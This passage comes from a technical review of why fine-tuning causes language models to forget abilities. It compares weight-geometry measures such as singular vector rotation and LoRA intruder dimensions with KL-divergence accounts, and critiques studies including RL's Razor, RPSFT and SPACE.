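The results really conflict only for GPT-J. In Suresh and Hariharan's test, its efficacy dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits and returned to 98% at 10,000. Under the stricter definition and with single edits, Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% and 82.6% at the same points. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to repair a broken model, so the low score at 5,000 may be an evaluation error, a possibility Suresh and Hariharan leave open. MMLU scores can't resolve this, because GPT-J scores only about 25 even after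 a few hundred edits, which is no better than guessing.

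## Fine-tuning while preserving the pretrained structure

Knowledge editing changes the weights for chosen facts, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of examples, such as solved maths problems, can change every weight matrix. If the model then does worse at tasks outside those examples, researchers call the loss forgetting. Several groups have compared weights before and after training to learn which changes accompany forgetting and whether preventing those changes preserves the model's abilities.

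### Comparing a model before and after training

Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of parts. Each part measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a singular value, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. These directions are called singular vectors, and the leading ones are those with the largest singular values.

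Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compare matrices in two ways. One is the relative change in the list of singular values:

change = ‖σ_after − σ_before‖ / ‖σ_before‖

If the singular values (4, 3) become (4, 3.5), the change is 0.5 / 5, or 0.1.

Training can also rotate the leading output directions. Let the columns of U₀ be the k leading output directions before training, and the columns of U₁ the k leading ones afterwards. The singular values of U₀ᵀU₁ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces that the two sets span. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means one contains a direction perpendicular to everything in the other.

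Principal angles compare the spaces that the vectors span, not the individual vectors. If training rotates two leading vectors by 45° within the plane they span, both principal angles are zero, even though each new vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with the one it replaced. This is common when two singular values are nearly equal, because a tiny change in the weights can then mix their vectors.

Researchers can also compare activations by running both models on the same unrelated paragraphs and computing, for each model, how similar its activations are for each pair of paragraphs. The CKNNA score then compares the two sets of similarities, counting only pairs that are close neighbours in both models. A score of 1 means that these neighbourhoods have the same arrangement. Rotating all activations together leaves the score at 1 because the score measures only how they are arranged relative to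 one another.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the ten leading singular vectors of each trained matrix with all the pretrained ones. In models trained with LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen matrix, they often found leading vectors unlike any pretrained vector. They call these intruder dimensions. A trained singular vector y is an intruder if

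largest cosine between y and any pretrained singular vector < ε

where ε is a chosen cutoff. Suppose y has length 1 and components of 0.5 along each of four pretrained vectors. Its largest cosine is 0.5, so it is an intruder at a cutoff of 0.6 but not at 0.4. Yet y is entirely a combination of pretrained directions. An intruder can therefore be a new mixture of old directions, and does not have to point somewhere the original matrix never used.

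Shuttleworth and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, and 7-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on mathematics, code or instructions. LoRA produced intruders in all of them, while full fine-tuning, which trains every weight freely, almost never did. The mathematics model had no intruders when the LoRA matrices had a rank of 2,048, which makes LoRA much more like full fine-tuning.

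In RoBERTa runs with different learning rates (the size of each training step), models with more intruders had higher loss on text like that used in pretraining (rank correlation 0.971). The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. But a higher learning rate changes the whole matrix more, so the correlation alone can't show that the intruders caused the higher loss.

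### Turning intruders up and down

To test for cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each trained matrix and changed its singular value:

new W = trained W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

A λ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the intruder, and values above 1 strengthen it. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, a λ of 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, a λ of 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy the same. Strengthening intruders made forgetting worse.

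In a control experiment, weakening ordinary singular vectors with similar singular values increased forgetting, so shrinking a large part of the matrix does not always help. But ordinary vectors carry what the model learned in pretraining, so weakening them is bound to hurt, whereas weakening an intruder mostly undoes part of the fine-tuning. A closer comparison would weaken an equally large part of the LoRA update that contains no intruder.

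Forgetting can also occur without intruders. Full fine-tuning on a single task produced no intruders, yet it caused more forgetting than LoRA in most of these experiments. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, however, each task added intruders to the LoRA models, and these models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did.

### How strong an update must be

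Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate the strength at which a LoRA update should produce an intruder. Each pretrained matrix has a threshold θ that depends only on its singular values. For a square matrix,

1 / θ = average of z / (z² − σᵢ²)

where z is a number slightly larger than the greatest singular value. The more singular values there are near the top, the lower the threshold. The formula assumes that the update points in a direction unrelated to the pretrained vectors.

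An intruder should appear when the LoRA update is scaled by θ divided by the update's largest singular value. If θ is 6 and the largest singular value is 4, the update would have to be 1.5 times as strong as training left it. If the largest singular value is 8, the factor is 0.75, so the trained model should already contain an intruder.

Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 LoRA adapters for seven models, in 9,840 tests of individual matrices. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured strength in 82% of cases, but guessing each adapter's own median would have succeeded in 83%. The formula was better at distinguishing matrices that had intruders after training from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5.

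The thresholds also explain why full fine-tuning produces no intruders. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it spread its changes over roughly 350–400 directions, and the strongest typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA, by contrast, has to put its whole change into a few directions.

### Equal size, different layers

Xie and Alanwar also ran one of the few experiments that hold the size of a change constant. They divided an adapter's matrices into those above and below their thresholds. They strengthened the update in one group or the other, adding the same total norm each time, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

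Strengthening the matrices above the threshold raised Mistral 7B's perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while strengthening those below it raised perplexity to 39. The paper describes this as a 240-fold difference. However, perplexity grows exponentially with the model's loss, and the loss rose by 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6. In Qwen and Llama, perplexity itself rose only about 1.5 times as much for the matrices above the threshold as for those below it.

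The location of a change therefore matters even when size is held equal, though how much depends on the model. However, the two groups contain different matrices, some of which may be more sensitive for reasons unrelated to intruders. Xie and Alanwar avoided this problem in another experiment by adding artificial updates of equal norm to the same 24 Qwen matrices. Concentrated updates in random directions produced intruders in every matrix, while updates along the leading pretrained vectors produced none. But they only counted intruders in that experiment and did not measure forgetting.

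Their attempts to reduce forgetting favour the simpler approach of halving the learning rate. They compared training Mistral on mathematics with standard LoRA, with LoRA whose update strength was limited according to the thresholds, and with LoRA at half the learning rate. They measured what the model retained with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short descriptions.

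| Training | Rise in perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 62.6% |
| Standard LoRA | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Strength limited by thresholds | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The perplexity in the third row comes from setting a separate limit for each matrix, and the accuracy ranges cover several versions of the method. Using one average limit for all matrices worked about equally well. A developer can use the thresholds to see before training that Mistral needs a smaller update, but the benefit came mostly from shrinking the update overall rather than from adjusting each matrix separately.

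### Two ways to train the same skill

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by examining published models. Qwen3 8B had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, while separate copies of Qwen3 14B had received one or the other and reached similar scores in mathematics. Reinforcement learning rotated the leading singular vectors only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged, including in models trained to search the web or use tools. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the vectors much more and caused larger changes in the singular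 values.

Their explanation starts from the way reinforcement learning works. Each step changes the model's output probabilities only a little, which limits the size of the weight change ΔW. A small weight change can rotate the k leading vectors only so far:

sin(largest angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / gap

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of ΔW, and the gap is the difference between the matrix's kth and (k + 1)th singular values. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.5, the vectors can rotate by at most 11.5°. If the gap is 0.05, the limit on the sine of the angle is 2, which allows any rotation because a sine never exceeds 1. Xie and Alanwar tested a similar condition on their LoRA updates, and it failed in all 9,840 cases because the gaps were too small. Reinforcement learning may make updates small enough for the limit to apply, but the stable geometry would then result from the small updates and wouldn't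 be a separate explanation.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the pretrained geometry guides the updates. They rotated some matrices in Qwen3 4B in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, then trained it. Two ordinary runs tended to change the same individual weights, but in the rotated layers this overlap fell to chance. The result is hard to interpret because rotating a matrix changes what each weight represents, so training could make the same functional change by altering different weights. The experiment also did not measure forgetting.

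### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. The learning rates overlapped, at 0.00001–0.00009 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.00001–0.00005 for reinforcement learning, so lower learning rates are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

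Activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed closer to the original model's after reinforcement learning (similarity 0.94) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.56), though the models had similar accuracy on the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to how far training moves the model's answers, measured by KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

KL divergence = Σ p(answer) log[p(answer) / q(answer)]

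where p is the original model's probability and q is the trained model's. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. Both trained models below are right 99% of the time:

| Model | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mostly removes C | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Copies examples that all say B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.20 |

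Reinforcement learning tends to resemble the case in the second row, because it works with answers the model already gives and rewards every correct one. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever answers the examples contain. The "razor" in the title is reinforcement learning's tendency to reach the solution closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning converges to that solution, under conditions that neural networks do not fully meet.

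A thorough test of the idea used a small network that labels images of digits. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one. The test measured forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes. The next table shows how well a curve based on each measure predicted forgetting.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Change in output probabilities (Euclidean distance) | 0.56 |
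| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. The low scores for weights and activations are evidence against the simplest version of the size explanation, that larger changes to them mean more damage. They are weaker evidence against a geometric explanation, because the table doesn't include rotation or the arrangement of activations.

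Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their proposed cause by manipulating it. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. The network forgot less after supervised fine-tuning on these labels than after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. So the example answers matter more than the training method.

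### A study that found the same rotation

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, reached a different conclusion about the weights. They trained Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, to play a card game in which the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. Singular values hardly changed in either stage, and the rotation curves for the two stages coincided, with angles starting at about 25–30° and rising towards 90°.

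The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues | Jin, Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 8B and 14B, others | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Training data | Mainly mathematics and code | Mathematics, chemistry, tools | Card game |
| Supervised learning rate | Varies by published model | 0.00001–0.00009 | 0.000001 |
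| Measurement | Leading singular vectors | Similarity of activations | All singular vectors |

The two results differ most seriously in how they were measured. Principal angles are always listed from smallest to largest, so a curve that rises towards 90° does not show that the leading vectors rotated least. Including every singular vector also makes the result hard to interpret. In a square matrix, the complete set spans the whole space before and after training, so every principal angle is zero no matter what training did. The published curves come from a rectangular matrix, where the angles can be larger, but they still do not isolate the leading vectors, which are the subject of Zhu and colleagues' finding. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other.

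The learning rate may matter as well. Jin, Lv and colleagues used a rate at least ten times lower than any that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for supervised fine-tuning of language models, and supervised training at such a low rate could well resemble reinforcement learning. In Xie and Alanwar's LoRA experiments, halving the learning rate in Mistral cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. With the original rate and a similar adapter, the share was 8–17% in Qwen and Llama and zero in OLMo 2. A comparison of two training methods on one model at one learning rate is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general.

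In the card game, supervised training first improved the models' play under an unfamiliar rule and then made it worse, while reinforcement learning restored some of the loss. If both methods produced equal rotations, the same angle can accompany opposite changes in ability, so the angle alone can't determine forgetting.

### Putting the old singular vectors back

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) later intervened on the weights in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. Replacing a trained model's singular values with those from an earlier checkpoint, while keeping its singular vectors, had almost no effect. Restoring the earlier singular vectors while keeping the trained singular values changed performance substantially in Llama but much less in Qwen. Restoring the 768 leading vectors in every layer recovered some of Llama's lost ability under the unfamiliar rule. They conclude that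 the rotation of singular vectors matters more than changes in singular values.

The comparison is uneven because training barely changed the singular values. Restoring them therefore does almost nothing to the matrix, while restoring all the singular vectors gives back almost exactly the old matrix. The second intervention confirms that the weight change caused the loss, which was already clear, but it can't separate the effect of rotation from that of the change as a whole.

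The same paper tested a more ordinary sequence of mathematics training. Qwen2.5 7B's average on six tests outside mathematics fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 54.6 with reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6. Reinforcement learning can evidently repair some forgetting, but it did not raise either model above its best earlier score.

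### Penalising rotation during training

Hangzhan Jin, who led both of these studies, is also the corresponding author of *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The method, RPSFT, adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

1. Before training, compute the singular vectors of each selected weight matrix W₀. Store the k leading output directions as U and the k leading input directions as V. The default k is 768.
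2. During training, compute UᵀWV. This small block describes how the current matrix W connects the protected inputs to the protected outputs.
3. Subtract the original block, UᵀW₀V, and add up the squares of the differences.
4. Multiply the total by λ, normally 1, and add it to the training loss. All the weights remain free to change, but changes inside the block now have a cost.

Suppose W₀ = diag(4, 2, 1) and k = 2, so the protected block is the top left 2 × 2 corner. If training puts 0.3 in the two positions that connect the first and second directions, the leading vector turns by 8.3° and the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If training instead puts 0.3 in the two positions that connect the first and third directions, the leading vector turns by 5.7°, but the penalty is zero because those positions are outside the protected block.

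RPSFT therefore penalises rotation among the protected directions but not rotation out of them, despite its name. It also penalises changes in the leading singular values. The group of 768 protected vectors is large enough for the leading few hundred to rotate substantially within it, and measurements showed that RPSFT reduced the rotation of the first 512.

As with the Fisher penalties in fact editing, the reason for protecting these directions is that the loss should be especially sensitive to changes in them. In the first attention layer, the leading 5% block accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients. The loss is therefore more sensitive to changes in the leading directions than average, although most of the sensitivity is in the other directions.

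The next table shows average scores after training on mathematics. "Other" covers six tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

| Model | Maths, original | Maths, ordinary | Maths, RPSFT | Other, original | Other, ordinary | Other, RPSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
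| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

RPSFT recovered about half of the small loss on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and about a quarter of the larger loss on the smaller Qwen. Llama had not lost anything on average. Training took 6% more computing time and considerably more memory. The activations stayed closer to the original model's, but the experiment can't show whether this closeness preserved the scores or was another effect of the same penalty.

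When k covers every direction, the method penalises all weight changes equally. That version limited learning more, which suggests that penalising only some directions helps. But at the same λ, it also imposes a larger total penalty, which could explain the difference. Comparing the leading block with a random block of the same size would test whether the choice of directions matters.

### Correcting a finished update

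Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, correct the weights after training. Their method, SPACE, needs only the original and trained weights, with no data or further training:

1. Subtract the original matrix W₀ from the trained one to get the update ΔW.
2. Compute the singular values and input directions of W₀. Keep the fewest leading directions whose squared singular values make up at least half of the total.
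3. Store these directions as the columns of V and compute the projector P = VVᵀ.
4. Remove the part of the update that acts on the protected inputs:

   new W = W₀ + ΔW(I − P)

   where I is the identity matrix.

For example, let W₀ = diag(4, 1). The squared singular values are 16 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 94% of the total and is the only one protected. Let the rows of ΔW be (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). The projection sets the first column to zero, which leaves (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). The input (1, 0) gave the output (4.2, 0.4) after training, and the projection restores the original output of (4, 0). The output for (0, 1) remains (0.3, 1.5), so the effect of training on that input is preserved.

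AlphaEdit uses the same kind of projection, but it chooses the protected directions from the inputs of known facts, whereas SPACE chooses them from the weights. SPACE does not fully preserve the singular vectors. In this example, training turned the leading input direction by 6.8°, and after the projection it is still 5.0° from its original position. The projection also reduces the update's norm from 0.73 to 0.58, so SPACE must be compared with a uniformly smaller update.

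Bao and colleagues' table shows the change in average score relative to the trained model before any correction. WiSE-FT moves all the trained weights part of the way back towards their original values.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | WiSE-FT | +0.78 | +2.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SPACE | +2.85 | +2.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | WiSE-FT | −1.14 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | SPACE | +2.41 | +1.52 |

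On the smaller model, SPACE recovered more than shrinking the whole update did in mathematics, but only slightly more on the other tests. On the larger model, it did clearly better on both kinds of test. It also had the highest averages among nine correction methods on both models. These results favour choosing which directions to correct over shrinking the whole update, though the evidence would be stronger if the two methods had left updates of the same size.

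SPACE reversed only about a third of the worst forgetting. Qwen3 14B's instruction-following score fell from 65.4 to 48.8 during training, and SPACE raised it to 54.1.

### Cause or accompaniment?

The interventions show that changes in weight geometry can cause forgetting. Weakening intruder dimensions reduces forgetting with little loss of the new skill. Strengthening updates by the same total norm does more damage in some weight matrices than in others. SPACE restores some abilities, while shrinking the whole update uniformly does not restore them on one of the two models. If geometry only accompanied forgetting, correcting it after training should help no more than shrinking the update in any other way.

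The research on intruders and the methods RPSFT and SPACE associate harm with different geometric changes. Intruders are strong new directions unlike any pretrained vector, and updates along the leading pretrained vectors don't create them. RPSFT and SPACE assume that changes along those leading vectors are the ones to avoid. SPACE would leave in place an intruder that responded only to unprotected inputs. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different kinds of training: the evidence about intruders comes from LoRA, while the main tests of RPSFT and SPACE used full fine-tuning. But a low rotation score or an absence of intruders doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

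The change in behaviour, measured by KL divergence, predicted forgetting across training methods far better than the size of the weight change did. Choosing labels to reduce this divergence reduced forgetting even in supervised fine-tuning. Geometry may still matter, because training can change a model's answers only by changing its weights. A model may forget because its training examples require a large change in behaviour, and the geometry of the update may then affect which unrelated abilities suffer. Shenfeld and colleagues leave this link unexplained but mention interference between representations as one possibility.

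A decisive experiment would train several models to the same accuracy, KL divergence on the new task and total weight change, but with different amounts of rotation or different numbers of intruders. If forgetting still differed, geometry would have an effect of its own. Until someone runs that experiment, the existing ones support geometry as a contributing cause whose importance varies widely between models. In Mistral, the most fragile model that Xie and Alanwar corrected, halving the learning rate helped at least as much as the geometric correction.
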